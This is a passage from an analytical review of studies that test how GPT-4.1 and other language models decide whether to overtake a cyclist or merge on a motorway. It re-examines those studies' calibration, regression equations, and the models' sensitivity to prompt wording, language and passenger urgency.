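Suryana and colleagues call this first stage calibration. They used it to find a model and template that gave stable answers and agreed with the experts, then held both fixed while the traffic changed. They counted how often each combination chose to overtake, which was their reference answer, and kept only the two with a perfect score, which were gpt-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning and gpt-4.1 with branching reasoning. The 28 out of 30 from gpt-4.1-mini did not qualify, though it is statistically hard to distinguish from 30.

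To choose between the two finalists, they compared the overtaking rates in all three situations, giving particular weight to the oncoming car, which they describe as the most safety-critical condition. There, branching reasoning led to overtaking in 93.33% of runs with unlimited answers, which the paper calls "strongly aligned with expert judgment". Step-by-step reasoning led to overtaking in only 30%, which the paper treats as a collapse.

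The experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed never made that judgment, because the opposite lane in their scene was empty. *CARE-Drive* defines the reference decision as one that can differ between scenes, but it applies the answer for the empty road to a road with an oncoming car.

The choice of template depends on this step. Each template has 180 runs across the three situations and two answer lengths, and the published rates are enough to rescore them:

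| Answer that counts as right when a car is coming | Agreement, step by step | Agreement, branching |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 61 of 180 | 93 of 180 |
| Stay behind | 103 of 180 | 97 of 180 |

If staying behind is the right response to an oncoming car, the advantage of branching reasoning disappears. Overtaking could still be justified, since 8.5 seconds, measured from beside the cyclist, may well be enough to finish the pass. But that argument rests on physics and doesn't show that the 93.33% figure reflects agreement with the experts.

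Selecting a prompt this way doesn't undermine the finding about the reason list, because the researchers compared prompts with and without the list before they selected anything. The selection matters more for the second stage, whose results come from a model and prompt chosen partly for overtaking readily in front of an oncoming car. With step-by-step reasoning, the baseline overtaking rate in the same scene would have been 30%, and the measured effects of the other cues might have been different.

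Stability alone would not be a better criterion, because the prompt without the reason list gave the same answer in all 30 runs. A fairer calibration would include scenes with different right answers, such as a clear road with a dashed line and a road where an oncoming car is too close to pass safely. A prompt that always makes the model overtake would then fail half the test. The researchers could also run the whole second stage with each template and show which results hold under both.

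Suryana and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say they chose branching reasoning for its agreement with the reference decision, not the quality of its reasoning, and that the responsiveness they observed may partly depend on this choice. They suggest testing several templates in parallel. They also warn that 30 runs per condition is few, that expressing the reasons differently might change the results, and that overtaking a cyclist is one of many situations in which reasons conflict.

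### Wording, option order and assigned roles

The warning about expression is serious because *CARE-Drive* tests only one version of its reason list. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) measured how much wording affects the answers to yes/no questions about driving, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They wrote two paraphrases and one negated version of each question and gave them to six small, openly available VLMs. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random variation can't explain a changed answer.

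On questions about bad weather, the models' consistency across paraphrases was between 78.5% and 87.1%. On questions about junctions from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, it was only 55.3% to 61.1%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models cope with rewording in general and struggle mainly with negation, but the junction results don't support the claim about rewording.

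The models had difficulty with negation. Adding "not" to a question should reverse the answer, and a model that guesses would be right half the time. Five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2% on the negated weather questions. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scored 73.4% on those but only 56.8% on the junction questions.

Some models also favoured one answer whatever the question. On the weather questions, Moondream 2B was right in 76% of cases when the correct answer was "yes" and 46.5% when it was "no". SmolVLM 2.2B favoured "no", with 43.8% and 85.8% respectively. A model that favours "yes" might answer "yes" to both "Should the car overtake?" and "Should the car stay behind?", so asking only one of these questions would make the bias look like a driving decision.

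*CARE-Drive* avoids this by naming two manoeuvres, but models can also favour a label or a position in a list. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that these preferences grow as questions get harder. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose option "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct. A common remedy is to rotate the answers through the positions, as *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) did with seven models. With two options, this only requires swapping "case 1" and "case 2" in half the runs, but Suryana and colleagues don't report doing so.

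A preference for one label can't explain their main result, because the labels stayed the same while the overtaking rate went from 0 to 100%. It could matter more where the model is nearly undecided, as with the 40% and 50% rates for unlimited answers. Both studies of option bias used general questions about pictures, so the size of the effect in driving decisions is unknown.

The assigned role is another part of the prompt that *CARE-Drive* holds constant. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested assigned roles on language models playing the board game Ludo and found their effects weak and unreliable. When told to play safely, the model Haiku captured opposing pieces in 88% of the situations where it could have made a safe move instead, up from 66% without the instruction. The strongest effects came mostly from a "greedy" role that named a concrete goal, advancing towards home. Ludo is only a loose analogy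 for driving, but the result is a good reason to measure how a role changes a model's driving decisions before relying on it.

*PersonaDrive* (2026) provides a dataset of paths for nine kinds of driver in the same scene, arranged by urgency and comfort. Researchers can use it to test whether a model's planned path changes steadily as the description of the driver becomes more urgent, which is stricter than testing for any change.

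Instructions can also affect different models in different ways. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive simulated cars towards a point where two lanes merge. The models received speeds and distances as text, with no images. The researchers then removed one part of the prompt at a time.

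With the full prompt, Gemini's cars collided in 25.45% of trials and o3's in none. Removing the instruction to avoid collisions raised these rates to 30.91% and 3.64%. Removing the instruction to behave like a human reduced Gemini's rate to 14.55%, while removing the step in which the model decides whether to go first or give way raised it to 38.18%. Most of the shortened prompts were tested in only 55 trials each, and no single change in Gemini's rate is clearly larger than chance would produce.

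Mohammad and colleagues also checked the models against five patterns in human merging, such as leaving a larger gap when one car has a bigger head start. With the full prompt, each model matched four of them. Without the step of deciding who goes first, o3 matched all five and Gemini matched three. These scores depend on whether effects pass a significance test in small samples, so a difference of one point means little. The gap between the models was larger when the researchers stopped reminding them of their previous acceleration plan, with o3 again matching all five patterns and Gemini only two. The researchers conclude that prompt designs don't carry over from one model family to another. *CARE-Drive* used three models from the same family, so it didn't test whether the reason list would make another company's model cross the double line.

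## Experiments that change the traffic and the passenger in an overtaking scene

With the instructions settled, Suryana and colleagues turned to the road. In the second stage of *CARE-Drive*, they kept gpt-4.1, the reason list and branching reasoning fixed and put an oncoming car in every scene. They then varied four contextual cues and the length of the answer:

| What changed | Values |
|---|---|
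| TTC with the oncoming car | 1.7, 3.4, 5.1, 6.8 or 8.5 seconds |
| Vehicle behind | absent or present |
| Passenger urgency | none, or a passenger in a hurry |
| Time behind the cyclist | 12, 18 or 24 seconds |
| Answer length | unlimited or a few sentences |

The experiment uses a full-factorial design, which tests every combination of cue values, for a total of 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 120 conditions. With 30 runs per condition, the model made 3,600 decisions. This design lets the cues vary independently. For example, exactly half the runs at every TTC include a vehicle behind, so a difference between runs with and without that vehicle can't come from a larger gap.

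### The fitted equation

Suryana and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the results, with p as the probability of overtaking:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015 TTC + 1.330 B − 0.872 U − 0.049 F − 4.184 L

TTC is rescaled so that 1.7 seconds is 0 and 8.5 seconds is 1. F is the time spent behind the cyclist, rescaled so that 12 seconds is 0 and 24 seconds is 1. B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the prompt asks for a short answer. The paper's commentary describes the starting point of the equation as having short answers, but under this coding L is 0 there, which means answers of unlimited length.

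The odds ratios for the four cues are below. The ranges are the paper's 95% confidence intervals, converted from coefficients to odds ratios.

| Cue | Odds ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| TTC, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 20.4 | 14.7 to 28.3 |
| Vehicle behind | 3.78 | 3.05 to 4.69 |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.418 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Time behind the cyclist, from 12 to 24 seconds | 0.952 | 0.74 to 1.22 |

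The range for time behind the cyclist includes 1, so the effect is not statistically significant.

For a car with an unlimited answer that has spent 12 seconds behind the cyclist and faces an oncoming car at a TTC of 3.4 seconds, the rescaled TTC is (3.4 − 1.7) / 6.8 = 0.25. The log-odds of overtaking are −1.953 + 3.015 × 0.25 = −1.199, which gives odds of 0.30 and an overtaking rate of about 23%. A vehicle behind adds 1.330 to the log-odds, raising them to 0.131 and the rate to about 53%.

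At 8.5 seconds with nobody behind, the log-odds are −1.953 + 3.015 = 1.062, or about 74%. A passenger in a hurry takes off 0.872, which leaves 0.190, or about 55%. The same arithmetic gives the remaining predictions for unlimited answers after 12 seconds:

| TTC | Neither cue | Vehicle behind | Hurried passenger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 s | 12% | 35% | 6% | 18% |
| 3.4 s | 23% | 53% | 11% | 32% |
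| 5.1 s | 39% | 71% | 21% | 50% |
| 6.8 s | 58% | 84% | 36% | 68% |
| 8.5 s | 74% | 92% | 55% | 82% |

We can also use the equation to express the effects of the other cues in seconds of TTC. Each extra second multiplies the odds of overtaking by about 1.56. A vehicle behind multiplies them by 3.78, as much as three extra seconds would. A hurried passenger lowers the odds as much as shortening the TTC by two seconds.

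The equation predicts about the same overtaking rate at a TTC of 3.4 seconds with a vehicle behind as at 6.4 seconds without one. This is worrying, because a vehicle behind doesn't move the oncoming car any further away. Suryana and colleagues present both the effect of TTC and the effect of the vehicle behind as signs that the model responds to safety. The TTC effect fits that description. For the effect of the vehicle behind, they cite research by Bumrungsup and Kanitpong (2022) on the social pressure that a close follower puts on the driver ahead, but giving in to such pressure can make a pass less safe.

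### Where the equation misses the raw rates

In the first stage, gpt-4.1 had already faced an oncoming car at a TTC of 8.5 seconds, after 24 seconds behind the cyclist and with nobody following. With branching reasoning and unlimited answers, it overtook in 28 of 30 runs (93.33%). For the same condition, the equation gives 1.062 − 0.049 = 1.013, which corresponds to an overtaking probability of about 73%. If that were the true rate, fewer than 1 in 150 sets of 30 runs would contain 28 or more overtakes.

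The equation seems to err in the opposite direction at the shortest gap, giving rates that are too high. Suryana and colleagues describe rates near zero at 1.7 seconds, while the equation gives 12%, and 35% with a vehicle behind. The 35% does not show that the model often pulls out with 1.7 seconds left, because a smooth curve fitted to all 120 conditions can predict overtakes where few or none happened.

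Part of the problem is that the equation has no interactions (terms that let the effect of one cue depend on another), so TTC has the same coefficient whether the car has waited 12 seconds or 24. In the raw rates, however, overtaking generally becomes more common as TTC grows when the car has waited 12 seconds behind the cyclist. After 18 or 24 seconds, overtaking levels off and in some conditions falls beyond the middle of the TTC range.

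Adding a term such as β₆ × TTC × F would let the slope for TTC vary with the waiting time. The equation still couldn't describe a rise followed by a fall. That would require a squared term or a separate coefficient for each TTC value.

Some of the falls may be noise. When overtaking rates are near 50%, two sets of 30 runs must differ by about nine runs for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Near 0% or 100%, a difference of six is enough. Suryana and colleagues describe one of the falls, between 6.8 and 8.5 seconds with a hurried passenger, as slight, and 30 runs per point are too few to confirm a slight fall. A large fall would matter, because a careful driver has no reason to become less willing to pass as the gap widens.

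Missing interactions also affect how we should read the result for time behind the cyclist. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a longer wait raises overtaking from 40% to 60% at a TTC of 5.1 seconds and lowers it from 80% to 60% at 8.5 seconds. These two large effects would cancel, leaving the single coefficient close to zero. The published coefficient therefore shows only that waiting has little effect on average, and the raw rates suggest that waiting does affect the model's decisions.

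The chosen values also make a null result more likely. All three waiting times are longer than the 10 seconds after which Suryana and colleagues assume that a cyclist becomes uncomfortable, so the experiment has no condition in which the cyclist is still at ease. For the passenger, spending 12 more seconds behind a bicycle at 13 km/h, on a road where the car could do 50 km/h, adds about nine seconds to the journey, a delay that might not matter to a sensible driver either.

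Suryana and colleagues suggest that the model may be following a cautious strategy. They compare it with older drivers, who were less inclined than younger ones to overtake after a delay in research by Llorca and colleagues. The experiment does not test whether the model resembles an older driver, so the comparison describes the result but does not explain it.

Answer length has the largest coefficient. With short answers the model almost never overtook, whatever the other cues, so most of what we know about those cues comes from the 1,800 runs with unlimited answers. In the first stage, unlimited answers took between 17 and 20 seconds on average, against 4 to 6 seconds for short ones. An oncoming car with a TTC of 8.5 seconds would have passed well before an unlimited answer arrived. The sensitivity in the table of predictions therefore comes from a version of the system that was too slow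 to act in time. When Suryana and colleagues connected the model to a simulated car, they used short answers.

### Two opposite effects of a vehicle behind

A vehicle behind made overtaking more likely at nearly every time to collision (TTC) in the second stage, but less likely in the first, where the opposite lane was empty. With branching reasoning, mentioning the vehicle in the first stage cut overtaking from 76.67% to 40% when answer length was unlimited, and from 96.67% to 3.33% when answers were short. Overtaking also fell with step-by-step reasoning.

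Chance can't explain a drop from 29 runs out of 30 to 1. The drop from 23 to 12 is less certain, but if the vehicle made no difference, a gap that wide would appear only about once in 100 comparisons. Thirty runs are too few to measure this drop precisely, and its true size could be anywhere from a little over 10 percentage points to nearly 60. The second stage measured the rise over 1,800 runs with the vehicle and 1,800 without, and even the low end of its range is an odds ratio of 3. Both effects are well supported for these prompts, and they go in opposite directions.

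However, the first stage used only a 24-second wait, while the second averages over three waiting times and five gaps. The second-stage condition most like the first-stage scene has a long gap of 8.5 seconds and a 24-second wait. In the first stage, the model had already overtaken in 28 of 30 runs with nobody behind, so a following vehicle could hardly raise the rate further. The increase in the second stage probably comes mostly from shorter gaps. A direct test would add an empty-lane condition to the second stage and run everything with the same prompt.

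This pattern is hard to justify. A queue forming behind the car would be a reason to overtake in both scenes, and a better one when the lane is empty. The follower may also leave the car unable to drop back behind the cyclist, but that is a reason to hold back in both scenes, and a stronger one when a car is coming. The follower might also pull out to overtake at the same moment, which is more likely when the lane is empty. That would justify the fall in the first stage, but not the rise in the second.

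The reversal may arise because the model interprets the follower differently in the two scenes. On the empty road, the follower could be the only hazard in the description, so the model might treat it as a danger. When there is also an oncoming car, the model might treat that car as the danger and the follower as social pressure. Suryana and colleagues report both results but don't discuss the reversal. This explanation is a guess, but they could look for such a difference in the explanations they collected from the model.

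A cue can reasonably have opposite effects in different scenes. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) gave three other language models written descriptions of motorway traffic. When the automated car was joining the motorway, a vehicle behind it made the models slightly more cautious. When another vehicle wanted to join ahead of the automated car, a vehicle behind made the models less willing to give way. The second response makes sense because slowing down to let someone in creates a risk of being hit from behind. However, the two motorway scenes involve different manoeuvres, whereas the car in *CARE-Drive* is considering the same pass both times.

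### Why a hurried passenger made the model more cautious

The odds of overtaking fell by more than half when the passenger was in a hurry, although Suryana and colleagues had expected them to rise. The raw overtaking rates were also consistently lower with a hurried passenger than without one, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the equation.

They contrast this with a study by Yao and colleagues (2026), in which time pressure made people drive more assertively. The participants were young men, who may not represent drivers in general, but the finding matches what the Delft experts expected human drivers to do.

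The proposed explanation, that the model puts safety ahead of efficiency, doesn't account for the fall in overtaking when the passenger is late. A model that disregards the passenger's time should behave the same whether or not the passenger is late. For overtaking to fall, something about the hurry has to count against it.

The model may associate hurry with accidents. Driving advice often warns people against taking risks when they are late, and a model trained on such text may treat a mention of hurry as a warning sign. Nobody has tested this in the cyclist scene.

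Another untested possibility is that the hurry changes how the model interprets the motive for breaking the law. If the passenger isn't in a hurry, the model can justify crossing the line as a way to keep the cyclist comfortable and traffic moving, whereas if the passenger is late, the same manoeuvre may look like breaking the law for personal convenience. The reason list might add to this effect, because with it the model has to weigh legality and fairness as well as efficiency.

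Branching reasoning could also matter because it makes the model list the risks of overtaking, and "rushing" is an easy one to add. Suryana and colleagues ran the second stage only with the branching template, so they can't say whether the effect would persist with step-by-step reasoning.

Finally, the effect could depend on how the cue is worded. The paper defines the cue as a passenger in a hurry but doesn't print the wording, though the code is public. "The passenger is late for work" describes hurry very differently from "the passenger is pressing you to go faster", which invites resistance. The researchers could compare several wordings and include an irrelevant sentence about the passenger's coat to check whether any extra remark has the same effect. They could also add a medical emergency.

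The fall in overtaking when the passenger is in a hurry is a fault only if the model should have overtaken without the hurry. At a TTC of 1.7 seconds, any overtake is reckless, so a cue that makes overtaking rarer is an improvement. But if a gap of 8.5 seconds is long enough to overtake with a relaxed passenger, it is also long enough with a late one, because the road and the cars are the same. At that gap, the model gives a slower ride to the passenger who most needs to save time.

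A designer might still prefer this to a model that overtakes more readily when the passenger is in a hurry, since passengers would soon learn to claim that they were late. But a model that ignored hurry would also remove that incentive, without penalising people for mentioning it. The result fits poorly with the standard of meaningful human control. If hurry is a reason to overtake, it should make the model more likely to do so, not less, and if it's irrelevant, it shouldn't affect the decision.

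Bao and colleagues found that urgency made their models more willing to overtake in a text-only cyclist scene, so the direction of the effect isn't the same for all language models either.

### One picture for every condition

In the second stage, every prompt included the same image, a view from the driver's seat showing the cyclist and an oncoming car. The researchers varied TTC, the vehicle behind, the passenger and the waiting time only in the accompanying text.

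This makes sense for the vehicle behind and the passenger, but the picture couldn't match every TTC described. Suppose it shows an oncoming car 150 metres away. If the two cars are closing at 63 km/h, they will meet in about 8.5 seconds. To meet in 1.7 seconds, they would have to close at more than 300 km/h. Suryana and colleagues count TTC from the moment the car is beside the cyclist, so the figures for the picture would differ somewhat, but one image still can't fit all five TTC values.

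The odds ratio of 20.4 therefore measures the effect of changing a number in a sentence. It shows that gpt-4.1 associates a larger number of seconds with a safer pass. It isn't evidence that the model can estimate a car's distance from the picture, since a language model without vision might produce the same results. We also don't know whether the model detected that the text and the picture disagreed.

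In the first stage, the picture changed between the empty road and the oncoming car, but the text changed with it, so that comparison can't separate their effects either. A simple addition would be to rerun the 120 conditions with a blank image. If the rates stayed the same, the picture would have had no effect on them.

In a real car, some other part of the system would have to measure TTC and pass it to the model as text. That's a reasonable design, since radar measures distance and speed directly, but it means the results apply only to a system that receives correct numbers, not to one that relies on the VLM to read the road. Newer models still have difficulty reading traffic scenes. *OmniTraffic* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on questions about such scenes. The best model answered 72.4% correctly, compared with 92.9% for people without special training.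 The models were good at recognising conspicuous things such as special vehicles, but much worse at relating what they saw to the layout of a junction or to changes over time.

### Cause and effect

In their discussion, Suryana and colleagues drop the causal aim stated in their abstract and claim only "systematic associations" between the reasons in the prompt and the decisions. This is more cautious than necessary for the second stage. An association may not be causal if something else varies along with the cue. Human drivers in a hurry, for instance, may also be younger or drive at busier times of day. Here the researchers assigned every cue themselves and crossed it with all the others. Each run was a fresh request, so two conditions could differ only in the text about the vehicle behind, apart from random variation in the model's output. The average difference in their decisions is a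 causal effect of that text. If OpenAI changed the model during the experiment, that could in principle distort the comparison, and running the conditions in random order would protect against this.

This causal claim covers only one picture, one prompt and one way of describing each cue. The 3,600 trials make the estimates for that prompt precise, but they don't show that another description of the same vehicle would have the same effect. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar's results on paraphrased driving questions are a good reason not to assume it would.

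The experiment also can't show why the text had its effect. The model might overtake more with a vehicle behind because it gives weight to keeping traffic moving, because its training data contains many stories about impatient queues, or because of some unidentified feature of the prompt. All three would give the same odds ratio. The withdrawal is justified if "reasons" means considerations that the model itself acts on.

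Suryana and colleagues conclude from the second stage that the human reasons in the prompt "interact with situational variables" to shape decisions, but every run in that stage included the list of these reasons. They would need to run the same 120 conditions without the list to find out whether it changes how the model responds to traffic. Without the list, the model never overtook on an empty road, so it might never overtake in front of an oncoming car either. In that case, the cues would matter only once the list had made overtaking an option.

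### Newer models and related designs

Suryana and colleagues left GPT-5.2 out of the second stage, and no one seems to have published a replication of that stage with it or any other newer model. A replication would be easy to attempt. At the response times from the first stage, all 3,600 runs would take about 12 hours one after another, and less if a researcher sent several requests at once.

The closest later experiment suggests that the odds ratios wouldn't carry over unchanged. Mohammad and colleagues ran a merging experiment with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and used logistic regression to find which cues determined which car went first. A larger projected lead at the merge point made a car more likely to go first, for human drivers and for both models, but the effect of starting speed differed. For the same projected lead, people were less likely to go first when they started faster than the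 other car, with a coefficient of −3.30. The coefficient for o3 was −0.57, which was too small to distinguish from zero. For Gemini it was +2.12, meaning that the model was more likely to go first when it started faster.

Those models received the same cue in the same prompt, and one responded in the opposite direction from humans. A single model's reaction to a vehicle behind the car or a passenger who is late could be just as specific to that model. The merging task had no pictures, cyclist or conflict with the law, so we can't use it to predict what o3 or Gemini would do behind a bicycle.

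In *PlanContext*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a related design on a much larger scale. They changed only the navigation command in 5,911 recorded road scenes, for example from "go straight" to "turn left", and kept the camera images and the vehicle's past movement the same. They compared the paths that 23 models planned for the next four seconds. These models were built for driving, and not all of them process language.

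The test includes cases in which the command should have no immediate effect. The car should take the new route if it is open now, wait if the junction is still some way off, and carry on if there is no such road or the car has already committed to a turn. A model therefore fails some cases whether it reacts to every command or ignores them all.

When the new route was open, the best model succeeded 22.46% of the time. Success required both the right decision and a safe path that stayed on the permitted road, so a model could fail without ignoring the command. One model, CLOVER, scored 94.48 out of 100 on a standard measure of driving quality but succeeded in 0.60% of these cases.

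*CARE-Drive* has no condition in which a cue should leave the model's decision unchanged. It could include a change that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the oncoming car. It could also add a vehicle behind when the oncoming car is so close that nobody should pass, and run that condition enough times to show whether the model still holds back.

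## Experiments with scenes described only in words

The images stayed the same throughout the second stage of *CARE-Drive*, so the model received every tested cue as text. Bao and colleagues used no images at all. They described everyday traffic to three large language models and asked what an automated car should do. This kind of test shows how a model uses the facts it is given, but not how well it interprets a road scene from images.

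### Four scenes and three options

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. All three were more than a year old when the paper appeared in August 2026. In the four scenes, the car joins a motorway, meets a vehicle trying to merge ahead of it, follows a cyclist, or approaches a pedestrian near a crossing. Each scene has an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative option.

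When the car is behind the cyclist, the aggressive option is to honk lightly and accelerate past. The neutral option is to close the gap a little, without honking, and see how the cyclist reacts. The conservative option is to slow down and follow at a safe distance. The options leave out the ordinary way to pass a bicycle, which is to wait for a clear road and go round it without honking. A model that favoured this had to either honk and pass or stay behind the cyclist.

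The descriptions varied in weather, light, road surface, distances, speeds, vehicle types and the passenger's urgency. The passenger was either in no hurry, in a hurry (such as being late for work) or in an emergency (such as needing to reach a hospital).

These cues can be combined in far too many ways to test them all, so Bao and colleagues drew 1,500 combinations at random for each scene. They divided these among the nine pairings of three models with three prompt languages (English, Chinese and French), which gives each model about 500 cases per scene. *CARE-Drive* instead ran 120 conditions 30 times each. Random sampling covers many more cues, but because no case appears twice, the fitted equation can't be checked against raw rates for a single condition.

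### How the ordered logit model works

Ordinary logistic regression handles two outcomes. For three outcomes with a natural order, Bao and colleagues used an ordered logit model, which places every case on a single scale of caution:

score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x is a cue, each a is its coefficient, and ε is random variation. A score below the lower of two thresholds means the aggressive option, a score above the upper one means the conservative option, and a score in between means the neutral option. A positive coefficient therefore means more caution. In *CARE-Drive*, a positive coefficient meant more overtaking, so the signs have opposite meanings in the two studies.

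If S is the score without the random part, and Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probabilities are:

P(aggressive) = Λ(lower threshold − S)

P(conservative) = 1 − Λ(upper threshold − S)

The neutral option accounts for the rest. In the cyclist scene, the fitted thresholds are −4.911 and −0.220, and the urgency coefficient is −1.901.

That coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values of a cue are spread. If the three levels of urgency are equally common, one step up is 1.22 standard deviations and lowers the score by about 2.33. With every other cue at its average, the equation gives:

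| Urgency | Honk and overtake | Close the gap | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | 7% | 93% |
| Late for work | 1% | 44% | 55% |
| Medical emergency | 7% | 82% | 11% |

The percentages only illustrate how the equation works, because they describe an average case that is half rainy and one-third GPT-4o, which no real case can be. They still show that urgency mostly shifts the choice from following to closing the gap, and much less often to overtaking.

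The model assumes that a cue has the same coefficient at both thresholds. A statistical test rejected this assumption in all three scenes where Bao and colleagues fitted the model. When they refitted the data without the ordering, every effect kept its direction and significance. The directions of the effects are therefore fairly reliable, though their exact sizes are less so.

### What changed the decision behind a cyclist

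Across the 1,500 cyclist cases, the models chose to overtake 163 times, to close the gap 210 times and to follow 1,127 times. Language models also tended to wait in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), where they controlled a simulated car, drove slowly and made almost no lane changes. Their instructions were to choose the "safest and most reasonable" action, which probably encouraged this caution.

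The main coefficients in the three scenes with enough variation to analyse were:

| Cue | Joining a motorway | Another vehicle joining | Following a cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger urgency | −1.982 | −2.029 | −1.901 |
| Rain | +2.793 | +3.343 | +4.222 |
| Night | +1.018 | +1.137 | +1.630 |
| Slippery road | +0.808 | +0.615 | +0.681 |
| More space ahead | −0.428 | −0.522 | −0.604 |
| Automated car is an emergency vehicle | −1.364 | −1.436 | −2.203 |
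| GPT-4o makes the decision | +2.483 | +0.865 | +3.650 |

Rain made the models more cautious, as it should, but the effect was strangely large. Rain matters to a driver mainly because it makes the road slippery and reduces visibility. The descriptions stated the road surface separately, and darkness also reduces visibility, yet in every scene the coefficient for rain was larger than the sum of the coefficients for a slippery road and night. The models may have learned to associate the word "rainy" itself with caution, without inferring how rain affects the car.

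More worryingly, urgency affects the caution score about three times as much as space does. Going from no urgency to a medical emergency lowers the score by about 4.7, while lengthening the space ahead of the bicycle from 20 to 300 metres lowers it by about 1.5. An emergency can justify some extra risk, but it doesn't give the car more room to pull back in.

A child on the bicycle had a coefficient of +0.707, which multiplies the odds of following by about four if half the cyclists were children. This effect is easy to defend because children are less predictable riders.

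An emergency vehicle behind the automated car made the models less cautious, with a coefficient of −0.446. The description didn't mention lights or a siren, and a preliminary test with both switched on gave much the same responses. The final equation has no term for the presence of a vehicle behind, which suggests that an ordinary one made little difference. In *CARE-Drive*, by contrast, having any vehicle behind nearly quadrupled the odds that the model would choose to overtake in front of an oncoming car.

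According to the paper's text, one standard deviation of the emergency-vehicle-behind cue adds 0.105 to the probability of overtaking. This looks about five times too large. The cue's coefficient is −0.446. The coefficient for the space ahead of the bicycle is larger in magnitude, at −0.604, but that cue adds only 0.029, so the emergency-vehicle-behind cue should add about 0.02. An effect of 0.105 would fit the coefficient of −2.203 for the automated car itself being an emergency vehicle, so the text probably gives the effect of the wrong cue.

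With English prompts, Llama 3.1 followed the cyclist every time and GPT-4o did so nearly every time. If they behaved the same way in Chinese and French, almost all of the 373 choices not to follow the cyclist came from DeepSeek-V3, which had only about 500 cases. The urgency coefficient in this scene would then mostly reflect DeepSeek-V3's behavior.

The equation hides this because it groups DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 together for comparison with GPT-4o. Behind a cyclist, DeepSeek-V3 often moved up or overtook, while Llama 3.1 never did, at least in English. The paper's general finding that Llama 3.1 is more assertive than GPT-4o doesn't hold for the English prompts in this scenario. A separate equation for each model would be clearer, and the public data could be used to fit one.

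Bao and colleagues also used another language model to sort the explanations by theme. In the cyclist scene, the explanations were mostly about safety, surrounding traffic and making progress, and less often about the passenger's needs. Two of the three models almost always stayed behind the cyclist, whether or not the passenger was in a hurry, which may be why the passenger's needs came up less often despite the large urgency coefficient.

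### Joining a motorway and making room for others

The models were much more assertive with other vehicles than with a cyclist. When the car was joining a motorway, they chose the aggressive option, accelerating into the lane even if the traffic had to brake hard, in 403 of 1,500 cases. They chose the neutral option in 476 cases and the conservative one in 621. When another vehicle wanted to join, they refused to make room in 214 cases, held their position but would back off if pressed in 343, and made room early in 943.

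Urgency had a similar coefficient in both motorway scenes. These scenes provide stronger evidence than the cyclist scene because the choices were more varied. Urgency also outweighed the timing of the merge. Bao and colleagues used the speeds and distances to calculate which vehicle would reach the merge point first. When the car was joining, the coefficient for arriving earlier was −0.162, about a twelfth the size of the urgency coefficient. When another vehicle was joining, arrival time had no significant effect.

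A driver joining a motorway needs to know who will reach the merge point first, because that largely determines whether someone has to brake. The passenger's appointment doesn't affect that. The models may have had difficulty calculating arrival times from several numbers, whereas "needs to reach a hospital" requires no arithmetic. If so, stating the arrival times directly should give them more influence on the models' decisions.

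### Differences between models and languages

In all three scenes, GPT-4o was more cautious than the other two models combined. Bao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may be responsible, but they can't test this because the companies don't disclose enough about how they trained the models. The difference is large enough that a manufacturer who replaced one model with another could change how the car drives, even if the prompt stayed the same.

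English prompts also produced more caution. Assuming each language supplied a third of the cases, the odds of a less cautious choice in the motorway-joining scene were almost five times as high in French as in English, and more than three times as high in Chinese as in English. A car sold in Montreal could drive differently in its English and French settings if the manufacturer translated the prompt as well as the menus.

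The ranking of French and Chinese is uncertain because the table and the text contradict each other on the scene in which another vehicle joins. In the table, Chinese prompts have a coefficient of −1.756 relative to French, which means they made the models much less cautious. According to the text, Chinese prompts made the models more cautious than French ones by 0.075, which would need a coefficient of about +0.75. The most assertive language in that scene was Chinese if the table is right, or French if the text is right.

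The other scenes don't show whether French or Chinese had the stronger effect. Their coefficients were similar when the car was joining the motorway, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, and the equation for the cyclist scene combined the two languages. The evidence for the abstract's claim that French had the strongest effect is therefore weak. Either way, driving decisions were most cautious in English.

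Bao and colleagues translated the Chinese and French prompts back into English and compared them with the originals to check whether the meaning had changed. On scales where 1 means a perfect match, the system prompts scored above 0.96 and the options at least 0.942. In a separate check, they found no difference in how commanding or polite the versions were.

These checks make a bad translation unlikely, but they don't prove that the language itself caused the difference. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar found that some models changed their answers to driving questions when the questions were reworded in English. Two English paraphrases might also score above 0.94 for similarity and still produce different driving. Adding several English versions of each prompt would show how far the language effect exceeds ordinary variation from wording.

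If the effect does come from the language, it could have several causes. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so the models' caution may carry over poorly to other languages. The models also divide Chinese and French text into tokens differently. French training data might reflect French driving habits, and Bao and colleagues cite a survey in which French drivers were more assertive than the European average. Changing the prompt language changes all of these at once, so this experiment can't separate them.

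### Why hurry had the opposite effect in CARE-Drive

Urgency made the models less cautious in all three of these scenes, whereas a hurried passenger made gpt-4.1 less likely to overtake in *CARE-Drive*. The two cyclist experiments differ in many ways:

| | *CARE-Drive* | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-4.1 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B |
| Urgency | none or in a hurry | none, late for work or medical emergency |
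| Oncoming car | in every case | not among the cues |
| Double solid line | in every case | not among the cues |
| Reason list | in every prompt | absent |
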